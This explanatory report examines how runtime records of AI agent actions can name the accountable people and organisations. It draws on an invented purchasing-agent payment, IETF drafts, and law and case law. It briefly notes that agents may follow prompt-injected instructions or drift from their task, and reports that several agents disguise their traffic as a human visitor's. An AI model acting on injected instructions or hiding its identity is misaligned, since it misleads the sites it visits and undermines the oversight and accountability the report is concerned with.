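# Naming the accountable party in runtime records of AI agent actions

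## What an action record shows, and why it may name no one

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by acting in other computer systems with little human supervision. With the right permissions, an agent can pay an invoice that a chatbot could only explain. Definitions differ on borderline cases. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, looked for four properties: the system works with minimal oversight, plans its own way to a high-level goal, changes things outside itself through tools, and handles instructions that leave details open. To make these properties testable, the survey required, among other things, at least three autonomous tool calls (requests the agent sends to other programs) and the ability to write data as well as read it.

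The system around an AI agent can record each action as it happens and sign the entry with a cryptographic key. Each signed entry is called an action record. Auditors, trading partners, insurers and regulators may later want to read it, and anyone who checks the record and bases a decision on it is a relying party. Relying parties often want to know who answers for the action. Software cannot pay damages or lose its job, so this must be a person or an organisation, called the accountable party. One action can have several accountable parties in different roles. A record can be authentic and technically thorough without naming any of them.

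### A payment by buy-7

Harbour Foods, an invented company, uses a purchasing agent named buy-7. Harbour Foods is the deploying organisation because it puts the agent to use and sets its task and permissions. It is also the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. The agent runs on a platform supplied by another company, the platform provider. Ben Okafor, head of procurement at Harbour Foods, is the agent owner, the named employee responsible for buy-7 over its life.

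On 14 October 2026 at 10:00 UTC, buy-7 pays an invoice for €18,400. Harbour Foods requires its controller, Ana Ruiz, to approve payments above €10,000. She is therefore the approver for this payment, the person whose job is to authorise one exact action before it runs. An agent of another company, Corvo Freight, then books the delivery.

A bare record of the payment might hold the agent's name, the type of action, the amount, the time, the result and a signature. Even if every field were correct, an auditor would learn that something called buy-7 successfully paid €18,400 but would find no mention of Harbour Foods, Ruiz or Okafor.

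Ordinary logs have much the same weakness. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) observe that a typical log records the event "payment executed" without clearly linking it to what the user wanted, who approved it or how the task passed from one agent to another. This is a particular problem for payments because, on their reading, financial rules such as the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the EU's PSD2 directive require transactions to be attributable and authorised.

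As a remedy, they propose that each participant keep its own records. The user's side records prompts and approvals, the agent's side records actions and delegations, and the outside service records what it carried out. A shared context travels with the requests to link these records. It contains a trace identifier, the identity of the acting entity and, "where applicable", the entity on whose behalf it acts. In their example, a traveller asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Three agents took part, belonging to the traveller, a booking agency and an airline. Without linked records, the traveller cannot tell whose agent went wrong, and therefore whom to ask for a refund.

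### What a digest, a signature and a log each prove

An action digest is a short fingerprint computed from the exact content of an action. SHA-256, a common method, turns an input of practically any length into 32 bytes. Changing €18,400 to €18,401 produces an entirely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two inputs with the same one. If Ruiz's approval contains the digest of the payment instruction, nobody can move that approval to another payment without being detected.

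*Agent Accountability* (Mih, Sato and colleagues, 2026), another proposal to the IETF, treats digest equality as a "join key", a way to establish that two pieces of evidence concern the same thing. Equal digests do not by themselves prove that the content is true, that anyone authorised the action or that the evidence is complete. If the payment system misreports the amount and every later party computes the digest from the misreported figure, all the digests will match.

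A digital signature also links a record to a key. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A successful check shows that whoever controls the private key signed these exact bytes and that they have not changed since. It does not show who controls the key, because a public key is only a long number until someone trustworthy connects it to a company or a person. In most designs the key belongs to the recorder, the system that writes and signs the action record. If the platform provider operates the recorder, the signature on buy-7's payment authenticates the platform provider's own bookkeeping and gives the auditor no evidence about the customer. Kühlewind and Birkholz also caution that an agent that records itself can supply useful operating data, but a third party needs something more independent before it can hold the operator to the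 record.

A transparency log is an append-only register, public or shared, that proves a record existed at a given time. The recorder submits the record, or only its digest, and gets back a signed receipt. If someone at Harbour Foods rewrote the October record in December, the new version would not match the October receipt. The IETF's design for such registers is called SCITT.

Mih and colleagues acknowledge two limits. Registration proves that a signed claim existed, but not that the claim is true. It also cannot guarantee that the recorder filed everything it should have, or that no contradictory record exists elsewhere. If buy-7 had paid the same invoice twice and the recorder had registered only the first payment, the log would show nothing wrong.

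### Two meanings of "attestation"

Engineers use the word "attestation" for two different kinds of evidence, and Kühlewind and Birkholz use it for both within one document.

Attestation in the older sense is evidence about a platform. The reference design is the IETF's RATS architecture (Remote Attestation Procedures), RFC 9334. A machine measures the software it has loaded, typically by computing digests of it, and signs the measurements with a key that the hardware protects. RATS calls this Evidence. A verifier checks it against known good values and Endorsements, such as a manufacturer's statement vouching for the hardware, and then issues an Attestation Result for the relying party. For buy-7, the result might show that the machine behind the record was running an approved, unmodified build of the platform provider's software. This is a good reason to trust the record's technical content.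 But unless the measurements cover customer settings, the platform would produce the same evidence if it were running an agent for another company.

In the second sense, an attestation is a signed statement about an event. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's words, such an attestation "binds a statement to a cryptographic identity", and the statement may concern an action, a delegation or an execution. An example is a signed statement that "Buy-7 paid this invoice at 10:00 UTC". The signer vouches that the payment happened but does not thereby accept responsibility for it, just as a notary who certifies a sale does not become the seller. If the statement includes a name, the reader has the signer's word for it but still needs to know how the signer obtained it.

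Runtime attestation is checkable evidence, produced while a system runs, about what the system is or what it did. "Attested" agent actions in a product description could refer to either kind of evidence, so a buyer should ask which. Tying evidence about the platform firmly to a particular action record is a separate engineering problem.

### Why the responsible party goes missing

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, describes a hypothetical investigation of unauthorised network access in which the logs show an agent identifying itself as a version of Claude, complete with build number. This doesn't establish that Anthropic, which makes Claude, ordered the intrusion, because the agent might equally have been working for one of the other companies in the story. The paper calls the missing connection between an AI action and the humans behind it "thin identity", and compares the regulatory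 use of that connection with banks' Know Your Customer checks.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view from the engineering side. It treats responsibility attribution as a separate requirement because a system can record an action and protect the record against tampering, yet still fail to show who was responsible. In the paper's example, agent A hands a task to agent B, which calls an outside service through a third-party add-on. The log shows B's call but not that A started the task. Corvo Freight's own log could similarly show its agent booking a delivery without linking the booking to buy-7's purchase.

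They also prove that if a rule depends on information that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log holds. For example, if no entry has a field for the approval in Harbour Foods' €10,000 rule, the auditor can neither establish a breach nor rule one out.

Part of the difficulty is that one company trains the model, another builds it into a product and a third deploys the product. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, "no single entity bears clear responsibility" in this arrangement. A business that configures an agent on someone else's platform usually cannot inspect the underlying model, and the platform provider cannot foresee every use. Each can accurately record its own part without mentioning the other.

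Some checks can arguably leave names out. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, calls liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent, but notes that a service can establish an agent's authority to do something without knowing which person granted it. The supplier that receives €18,400 may not need Ruiz's name, but an auditor testing the approval rule needs it, or at least a reliable way to get it.

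### Four questions about one action

Mih and colleagues break the auditor's problem into four questions, each with a label.

| Label | Question | Applied to buy-7's payment |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | Was the agent permitted to act? | Did Harbour Foods allow buy-7 to pay invoices of this kind? |
| WHO | Which accountable human authorised this exact action? | Did Ana Ruiz approve this €18,400 payment before it ran? |
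| WHAT | What did the agent actually do? | What amount did buy-7 send, and to which account? |
| AUDIT | Did the runtime enforce the rules correctly and in the right order? | Did the platform hold the payment until the approval arrived? |

They separate the questions because knowing an agent's identity and permissions does not show what it did. An agent with valid permission may follow malicious instructions hidden in a document (a prompt injection), rely on a fabricated tool result, or drift from its task. Each question gets its own evidence, which a relying party can check without trusting whoever produced the rest. The action digest or an explicit signed cross-reference links the pieces. Ruiz might sign with a key on her own device while the platform's evidence depends on a key in its hardware, so stealing one key would not give an attacker the other.

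WHO is narrower than its label suggests. In the July version of the draft, Mih and colleagues exclude from it the agent's identity and whether the approval was sufficient. They also separate "verified", meaning that the signature and digest check out, from "accepted", meaning that the relying party trusts the person who signed. So WHO covers Ruiz, but not Harbour Foods or Okafor, who is responsible for buy-7 in general and did not approve this payment. The evidence for CAN may lead back to Harbour Foods if the permission names its issuer.

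The draft also does not require an answer to every question for every action. If the invoice had been for €4,000, the company's rule would not have required anyone's approval, and the WHO part could properly have been left empty. The four questions are a good way to sort evidence, but they are not a list of the parties a record should name.

### How often agents disclose who runs them

Good figures on this are scarce, and the best survey measures something slightly different. Staufer and colleagues examined their 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers found no documented practice, for 21 of the agents, of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. Seven agents publish stable technical identifiers and network addresses that a website can check. Six use browser labels like Chrome's and local or residential connections, so that their traffic resembles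 a human visitor's. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs its web requests so the receiving site can confirm their origin.

The researchers worked from public material and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents, so they may have missed some undocumented disclosure. More importantly, they counted only whether an agent reveals that it is an AI or which product it is. Even ChatGPT Agent's signature identifies OpenAI's product but not the customer who sent it. Makers of business platforms generally pass the duty to inform people on to the customer, which for buy-7 would be Harbour Foods.

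A vendor's figure addresses the question more directly but deserves less confidence. Arkose Labs, a security company, reported that in the third quarter of 2026, 97.7% of the agent sessions it classified as legitimate carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites that figure along with others from a Cloud Security Alliance note, which pools vendor-sponsored surveys with differing methods. According to the note, agents share service accounts at 43% of organisations, and 31% allow an agent to work under a human user's identity. The second practice is arguably worse than recording no name, because the log then contains the name of a real employee who may have had no part in the action.

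### Where standardisation stands

The IETF has published two of the building blocks, RATS as RFC 9334 in January 2023 and the SCITT architecture as RFC 9943 in June 2026. The proposals for agent records are still Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after at most six months unless someone renews them. Both the Kühlewind and Birkholz draft and the Mih and Sato draft are individual submissions that no IETF working group has adopted. Some contributors also have their own designs at stake. Iman Schrock, for example, co-authored the Mih and Sato draft and wrote the proposal that serves as its first example for the WHO question.

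In May 2026 Kühlewind and Birkholz circulated a charter for a working group on auditing agents. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked for a "Birds of a Feather" (BoF) session, the IETF's format for a first discussion of a topic. (This AUDIT is not the one with the four questions.) The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

The session took place in November at the IETF 127 meeting in San Francisco. The IETF agenda set aside 30 of the 90 minutes for open discussion of scope and charter, and excluded presentations of solution drafts. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the participants backed a working group. Anyone who builds to one of these drafts now should expect field names, and possibly whole record types, to change.

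Mih and colleagues point to the EU AI Act, whose record-keeping duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, and to related work by agencies in the United States and Singapore. They note that none of these specifies a format.

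## Deciding which people and organisations to name

At least six parties were involved in buy-7's payment, and each could be called "responsible". Ana Ruiz is responsible for approving it, Ben Okafor for the agent, and Harbour Foods for the debt it settled. If a record had only one entry for "the responsible party", its designer would have to pick one and leave out the others.

When the roles are unclear, each party, from the model's developer to the user, has an incentive to leave the security risk to the others, Erik P argues in *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system).

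### Six roles

The principal decides what it wants done and bears the consequences. Harbour Foods owed the €18,400, and the money paid was its own. It answers to the supplier for the debt and for any order buy-7 places on its behalf. Trading partners need this name more than any other, because they need to know whom to hold to the deal.

The deploying organisation is often also the principal, but if an accounting firm ran buy-7 for Harbour Foods, Harbour Foods would be only the principal. Whoever deploys the agent answers for its settings and the rules it operates under, such as the €10,000 threshold. Regulators and auditors will look for the deploying organisation's name. The record should name the holder of each role even when one company holds both, because a reader who sees the name once cannot tell whether the company held both roles or the other was left out by mistake.

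An approver's role is much narrower. Ruiz decided only whether this one payment should go ahead. She can answer for how carefully she checked what she was shown, but not for whether buy-7 should be paying invoices at all. Her name is useful when a rule required a human decision and someone wants to check whether it was made.

Okafor, the agent owner, makes the longer-term decisions about buy-7: who may use it, when to review its permissions, and when to retire it. He is accountable for its upkeep and is the person to call if it starts paying the wrong people.

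The platform provider and the model developer are easy to confuse because both supply technology. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model plans. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions, and it may hold an action until a person approves it. The scaffold gives the model its tools and memory.

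The model developer trains the model, while the platform provider usually supplies the harness and much of the scaffold. If Harbour Foods had set the threshold correctly and the payment still went out before Ruiz approved it, the fault would probably be in the harness, and the platform provider would have to explain it. The provider's name also helps a reader judge the record itself, because the provider often runs the recorder.

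The model developer is less directly involved. It decides how to train and test the model, and it can answer for defects in it, such as regularly misreading amounts on scanned invoices. But it made no decision about Harbour Foods and probably doesn't know that buy-7 exists. The exact model version would help an investigator more than the developer's name, and it normally identifies the developer too.

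### Three payments compared

| Role | €18,400 invoice | €4,000 invoice | Purchase by a private consumer's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Harbour Foods | Harbour Foods | The consumer |
| Deploying organisation | Harbour Foods | Harbour Foods | None in the strict sense; the company offering the agent does part of the job |
| Approver | Ana Ruiz | Nobody | The consumer, if the agent asked before buying |
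| Agent owner | Ben Okafor | Ben Okafor | Nobody |
| Platform provider | The supplier of buy-7's platform | The supplier of buy-7's platform | The company offering the agent |
| Model developer | The company that trained the model | The company that trained the model | The company that trained the model |

For the €4,000 invoice, it is better to record that the company's rule required no approval, and to identify that rule. Entering Okafor as approver to avoid an empty field would be false, because he never saw the invoice. The human decision that matters came earlier, when Harbour Foods allowed buy-7 to pay small invoices alone. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) would always place responsibility there, with the people who configure an agent's operating limits, on the ground that the agent exercises no judgement that anyone could hold to account.

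Deciding whom to name is harder when the agent acts for a consumer. Flanagan asks who is responsible when a personal agent, told to book a trip within certain limits, goes over budget. Harbour Foods wrote its own payment rule and employs people to watch the agent, but a consumer may only have typed a figure into a box, while the company offering the agent decided whether that figure was a hard limit or a hint. The consumer is still the principal, but the record is only useful in a dispute if it also names that company and preserves the consumer's instruction.

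### How the law connects a machine's act to a person

Courts and tribunals can identify the party responsible for a machine's actions without an action record, as British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal did in the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt had booked flights after a grandmother's death. According to Air Canada's chatbot, passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The web page the chatbot linked to ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

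Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The phrase is the tribunal's, although press reports have attributed it to the airline. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that Air Canada is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

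Moffatt proved what the chatbot wrote with a screenshot. Nobody identified the employee who had configured the chatbot or the company that had built it, and the outcome did not depend on who they were. The case is weak authority because it is a small-claims ruling on negligent misrepresentation and the airline never explained its own argument, but the reasoning agrees with rules that apply much more widely.

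The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model statute from 1999. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every US state except New York have adopted it. Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters' comments say this includes the acts of an "electronic agent" the person uses, because the law treats the agent as a tool. Their example is a computer that sends out a purchase order when stock runs low. Under section 14 of Maine's version, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

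UETA's drafters had preset programs in mind, but they foresaw agents that might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. UETA largely leaves payment systems to other law. If a US state's law governed Harbour Foods' purchase, UETA would help attribute buy-7's order to the company, but separate banking rules would govern the transfer of the €18,400.

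The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), from the UN's commission on international trade law, covers newer systems but binds no one until a state enacts it. Article 7 attributes an action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, it attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny attribution.

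Under the official guide to the Model Law, that person is whoever has the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating limits, who benefited, the nature of the contract and usual practice in the trade. The person need not have known about the individual operation.

For buy-7, these factors point to Harbour Foods, whether or not Ruiz approved. The guide also recognises that the user may be acting for someone else. It does not change the ordinary law of agency, so an employee who runs an agent at work does not become the buyer. A platform provider does not become the user just by operating the platform.

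An optional article 8 limits when the other party can rely on a surprising action. If buy-7 agreed to pay a hundred times the market price, the agreement would still be attributed to Harbour Foods. But the supplier could not rely on it if Harbour Foods could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. It bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The wording is broad enough to cover the model developer, the platform provider and the deploying organisation. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), found no example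 of a defendant succeeding with this defence, and stresses that claimants must still prove every element of their case.

The enacted text expressly lets defendants bring evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, although business groups had feared that the bill would shut out all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Separate role names help defendants present such evidence. If Harbour Foods wanted to argue that the platform had released a payment too early, it would need evidence that distinguishes its own setting from the provider's execution.

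The UK's consumer and competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (2026), also tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed or provides it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published in July 2026, covers non-deliberate harm. According to Freshfields, it starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, so the law must allocate responsibility among persons. The statement is not legally binding (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026).

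### What a name in the record can prove

UNCITRAL's guide separates three matters that designers of records tend to treat as one. Authentication establishes that a message came from a particular person. Attribution links a machine's output to a person rather than to the machine. Liability is the legal consequence, and it depends on other law, such as contract or negligence. Attribution is usually a preliminary step towards liability, but the guide states explicitly that attribution alone does not establish it.

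An action record can authenticate a signature and supply evidence for attribution, but it cannot make anyone liable. If a configuration error led the platform to record Corvo Freight as the deploying organisation, Corvo would owe the supplier nothing, although it might have to spend time and money showing why. Harbour Foods would still owe its debts even if someone deleted its name from every record.

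UETA treats signatures in a similar way. A party may prove in any manner that a record was someone's act. Passing a technical check affects the weight of the evidence, but the Act gives the record no special presumption. A valid signature under Harbour Foods' key would help a supplier answer the claim that a hacker had placed the order, but Harbour Foods could still try to prove that someone had stolen the key.

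Erik P proposes a stronger measure, an attestation of liability that binds a responsible party to an action before the system lets it run. This could work as a technical gate that blocks a payment when no responsible party is named. But the obligation would have to come from the party's own agreement or from a statute, because a platform cannot impose a debt on a company by writing its name in a field. Under Article 7 of the Model Law, Harbour Foods and its supplier could agree that any order validly signed with a certain key counts as Harbour Foods' order. Their contract would then give the record legal force between them. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, a joint project with UNCITRAL, is meant to supply standard terms for such arrangements while legislation is pending.

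The tribunal rejected Air Canada's defence because the airline relied on the terms of its tariff but did not produce the relevant part. A deploying organisation that cannot show who approved a payment may have its defence rejected for the same reason.

### The named employee as scapegoat

An entry in the record carries a personal risk for Ruiz. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a failure can fall on a human who had little control over an automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that here the technological system is protected at the expense of the nearest human operator. The article covers public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, but Elish argues that these perceptions can carry over into formal inquiries.

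Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. Operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they mistakenly shut off pumps that should have kept running. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Two weeks after the meltdown, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline.

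An approval button can produce the same mismatch on a small scale. Elish recounts that in 2015 Tesla proposed having drivers approve an automated lane change by clicking the turn signal. The click would make the driver responsible for a manoeuvre the software had chosen.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who handled 300 proposals a day from a loan-servicing agent and approved freezing customers' accounts. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves 96 seconds for each proposal. The work argues that, under EU and Indian data protection law, the organisation remains accountable and the reviewer's approvals are evidence that its oversight design failed. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) expects people to start approving by rule of thumb wherever systems send them too many requests.

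*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) offers a useful test for telling an accountable person from a scapegoat in a crumple zone. Both have something to lose, but only the accountable person has room to decide.

One reply to the objection is to record what Ruiz could see, decide and stop, as well as her name and approval. Suppose a fraudster had changed the supplier's bank details before the payment. If Ruiz's screen showed only the supplier's name and the amount, she approved only those two details, and the next person to question is whoever designed the screen. If it showed the new account number with a warning, and she could have held the payment for a day, her approval makes her much more accountable. The record should also show whether a refusal would have blocked the payment or only logged her objection, and how many other requests she handled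 that hour. The system has to capture all this as it happens. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* warns against relying on an agent's own explanation, which it regards as a story made up afterwards.

This reply works reasonably well in an audit or a lawsuit, where somebody reads the whole record. Software can log what it displayed, which buttons it offered and how long the page stayed open. Ruiz can use that evidence to defend herself, and her employer will find it harder to present a hurried click as a considered judgement.

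It works less well against public blame. Elish finds that crumple zones tend to form right after a publicised accident, before anyone has studied the evidence. By contrast, the operators of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that overdosed patients in the 1980s, largely escaped blame. Those accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already placed the fault with the manufacturer. Even good evidence may not be enough. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island documented the systemic problems at the plant but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

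Harbour Foods or its platform provider would write the part of the record that describes Ruiz's powers, and both have an interest in making her control look ample. A log can show that a "reject" button existed, but not that her manager complained whenever she used it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes the more general point that inspection records and documented agendas can make it look as if someone exercised control when nobody did.

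So the extra detail improves the evidence about an approver but gives her no more control. If an honest description would show that Ruiz could not have judged the payment, Harbour Foods should fix the approval step. Until it does, the record should not present her click as a meaningful authorisation.

### A person, an organisation, or both

There are strong reasons to name the organisation in almost every record. The law generally attributes the agent's act to it, it has money to pay a claim, and it is likely to outlast any one employee's time in the job. The supplier who wants to be paid needs only the name "Harbour Foods".

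Naming only the organisation gives the auditor an incomplete answer. The €10,000 rule requires a decision by a particular officer, and the company's name does not show whether the controller made it or a junior clerk clicked in her place. It also makes it easy for everyone inside to say that "the process" approved the payment. *A Moral Agency Framework* rejects this in public administration, where it holds that responsibility for every outcome must end with human beings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* keeps accountability with the organisation. The two positions are compatible if the organisation answers to outsiders for the result, while named people answer inside it for the decisions they made.

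Naming only a person is the worst choice. It leaves the company that set the rule and chose the software out of its own record. The supplier cannot collect €18,400 from Ruiz, and a reader who finds only her name will naturally look to her first when something goes wrong.

A sensible default is to name the principal and the deploying organisation in every record of a business agent's action. The record should name the approver only if that person decided on this exact action and could have refused it. For the agent owner, a reference that leads to whoever held the post at the time is usually enough, since Okafor's identity matters for following up a problem but seldom for proving who authorised a payment. The record should also name the platform provider and the model version, in case the software fails even though Harbour Foods and Ruiz made no mistakes.

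## Choosing the fields

If Harbour Foods used a single field reading "responsible: Harbour Foods", the supplier might be satisfied, but an auditor could not tell which role the company had, who supplied the name, or whether the name was correct on the day of the payment. Lawmakers in a few regulated sectors have already decided what such an entry must contain.

### Rules that already require names

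Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires every high-risk AI system to be able to log events automatically over its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. This general duty doesn't mention people. Paragraph 3 adds requirements for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that match passers-by against a watch list. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12*, these systems must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the results. Verification is needed because Article 14(5) generally forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

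The rule does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics among these systems.

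Investment firms in the EU already name decision-makers when they report trades to regulators under the MiFID II rules. Article 8 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590 requires the report to identify the person or algorithm inside the firm that made the investment decision, if the firm was trading for itself or had discretion over a client's money. Article 9 requires the same for the person or algorithm responsible for executing the trade. If several people made the investment decision, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. The firm must identify each algorithm by a code, use that code consistently, and never reuse it for another algorithm.

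Both fields can name an algorithm instead of a person. The regulator can still find someone to ask, because the report separately identifies the firm. Guidelines from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) tell firms to enter "NORE", the code for an empty role, if a client or another outsider decided how to execute the trade. ESMA consulted on changes to the regulation in October 2024, so anyone copying the regulation's codes should check the current consolidated text first.

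The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a shorter rule for electronic signatures, 21 CFR 11.50. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. These details must also appear whenever someone displays or prints the record. The meaning is easy to forget, but without it, "Ana Ruiz, 14 October, 09:52" could mean that she approved the payment or only that she looked at it.

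Although none of these rules covers buy-7's invoice payment, they are useful models because their drafters had to decide how to handle several decision-makers, software acting in a decision-maker's place, and roles that nobody fills.

### What the proposals for agent records contain

Current proposals are generally much more exact about the action than about the people behind it.

The sample action record in Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft has a `delegation_chain`, as well as `actor` (the agent) and `on_behalf_of` fields that each contain a type and an identifier. They describe all these field names as placeholders. For buy-7, `on_behalf_of` would presumably hold Harbour Foods. But the actor types they plan to define are AI agent, sub-agent, tool, service and human. Organisation isn't included, so a reader might not know whether an identifier belongs to a company or to one of its employees.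 Ruiz's approval would go into a separate record of how the agent's permissions changed and who changed them.

*Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents* (Dembowski, 2026) describes a format called AgentLedger. Every record must contain a `principal_id`, an opaque string for the person or organisation that authorised the agent's cryptographic keys. "Opaque" means that the format does not specify what the string looks like, so Harbour Foods could validly enter its company name, Okafor's email address or a random code. Someone may also have authorised buy-7's keys months before this invoice arrived, and the format has no field for the person who approved the invoice. This version of the draft expired on 22 October 2026.

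The Noa draft, *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), requires a "principal class" field with one of four values: HUMAN, SERVICE, POLICY or SANDBOX_SIM (a simulation). The approved €18,400 payment would probably be recorded as HUMAN and the €4,000 payment as POLICY. Toraman states explicitly that the class does not identify anyone and that a verifier must not infer an identity from it.

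Noa also has an optional `approval.by` field, which could contain Ruiz's name. Toraman warns that this is only a label. A record that names someone who has never held a key passes the same checks as one that names the real approver. The recorder's signature prevents anyone from changing the name later without detection, but it is not evidence that Ruiz approved anything.

The Agent Action Capsule is best at naming the organisation. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) requires an `operator`, defined as "the accountable tenant the action was performed for". A tenant is a customer on a shared platform, so the operator would be Harbour Foods. The definition works less well if an accounting firm runs buy-7 for Harbour Foods, because one field then has to name both the principal and the deploying organisation. A valid signature also doesn't show that the signer was entitled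 to act for the named operator. Mih leaves that check to the relying party.

A second required field, `developer`, holds the identity and version of the agent in the capsule, so the correct entry is something like "buy-7, version 12", not the company that built the model. In the companion draft, Mih and colleagues ask for "the agent developer and version", which sounds more like a company, so two implementers could easily fill this field differently.

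For approvals, the capsule records whether a human, a policy or the other party to the deal made the decision. A separate flag, `human_disposed`, may be true only if a human acted. This rule helps prevent automatic approvals from being presented as human ones, but the capsule still doesn't include Ruiz's name.

*Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) makes the whole `actor` field optional. If the field is missing, the signature covers the same bytes as if the format had never included it. A valid record can therefore leave out both the agent and its user without any sign that something is missing.

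| Format | Where Harbour Foods could appear | Where Ana Ruiz could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | `on_behalf_of` | A separate record of the change in permissions |
| AgentLedger (Dembowski) | `principal_id`, in any form | No field |
| Noa (Toraman) | An optional `tenant` label | An optional, unchecked `approval.by` label |
| Agent Action Capsule (Mih) | `operator`, required | No name, only "human" |
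| Sahu | No dedicated field | Perhaps `actor.user`, optional |

### Eleven places left open for an approval

The weak treatment of approvals goes beyond these five formats. In *Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records*, Schrock (2026) reviewed the public texts of related work and found eleven documents that reserve a place for human authorisation without defining what belongs there. Nine are Internet-Drafts, and the others are a charter for work on agent communication and a body of work on "intent chains".

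| Document | Place that Schrock identifies |
|---|---|
| Agent Action Capsule (Mih) | An approver's decision whose authority is opaque |
| Permit profile (Munoz) | A placeholder for the authority behind a permit |
| Agent Audit Trail (Sharif) | A "human override" field |
| ATP (Bates) | An optional actor in a graph of where things came from |
| AIGA (Aylward) | A reserved extension in a machine's certificate |
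| Delegation receipts (Nelson) | Approval by several people, which the draft puts out of scope |
| CHEQ (Rosenberg) | The signature on a confirmation, still to be determined |
| PSEA (Yossif) | The result of a check that a person was present, also out of scope |
| Audit architecture (Kühlewind and Birkholz) | A "signed grant" and responses to approval requests |
| Charter on agent communication protocols | "Confirmation and evidence requirements" |
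| Intent chains | An approval reference with no stated meaning |

The list is good evidence that designers keep postponing the same problem, but the eleven cases are not equally serious. A signature marked "to be determined" leaves a format unfinished, while a draft that puts group approval out of scope has limited its subject, which is a legitimate choice. Schrock, whose own format would supply the missing evidence, offers the list for the documents' authors to correct or adopt and does not claim that any of them endorses it.

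Some entries are already out of date. Schrock worked from the first version of Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), which proposed separate work on how an agent asks a person for approval and receives the answer. The September version drops that item and mentions approvals as part of a broader record of conversations. The capsule has moved from version 01 to version 06, where the opaque authority reference is only for decisions that no human made. That leaves even less room for Ruiz in that part of the record. A new version of Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* (2026), published in August, has mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the kind of action, the outcome and a trust level.

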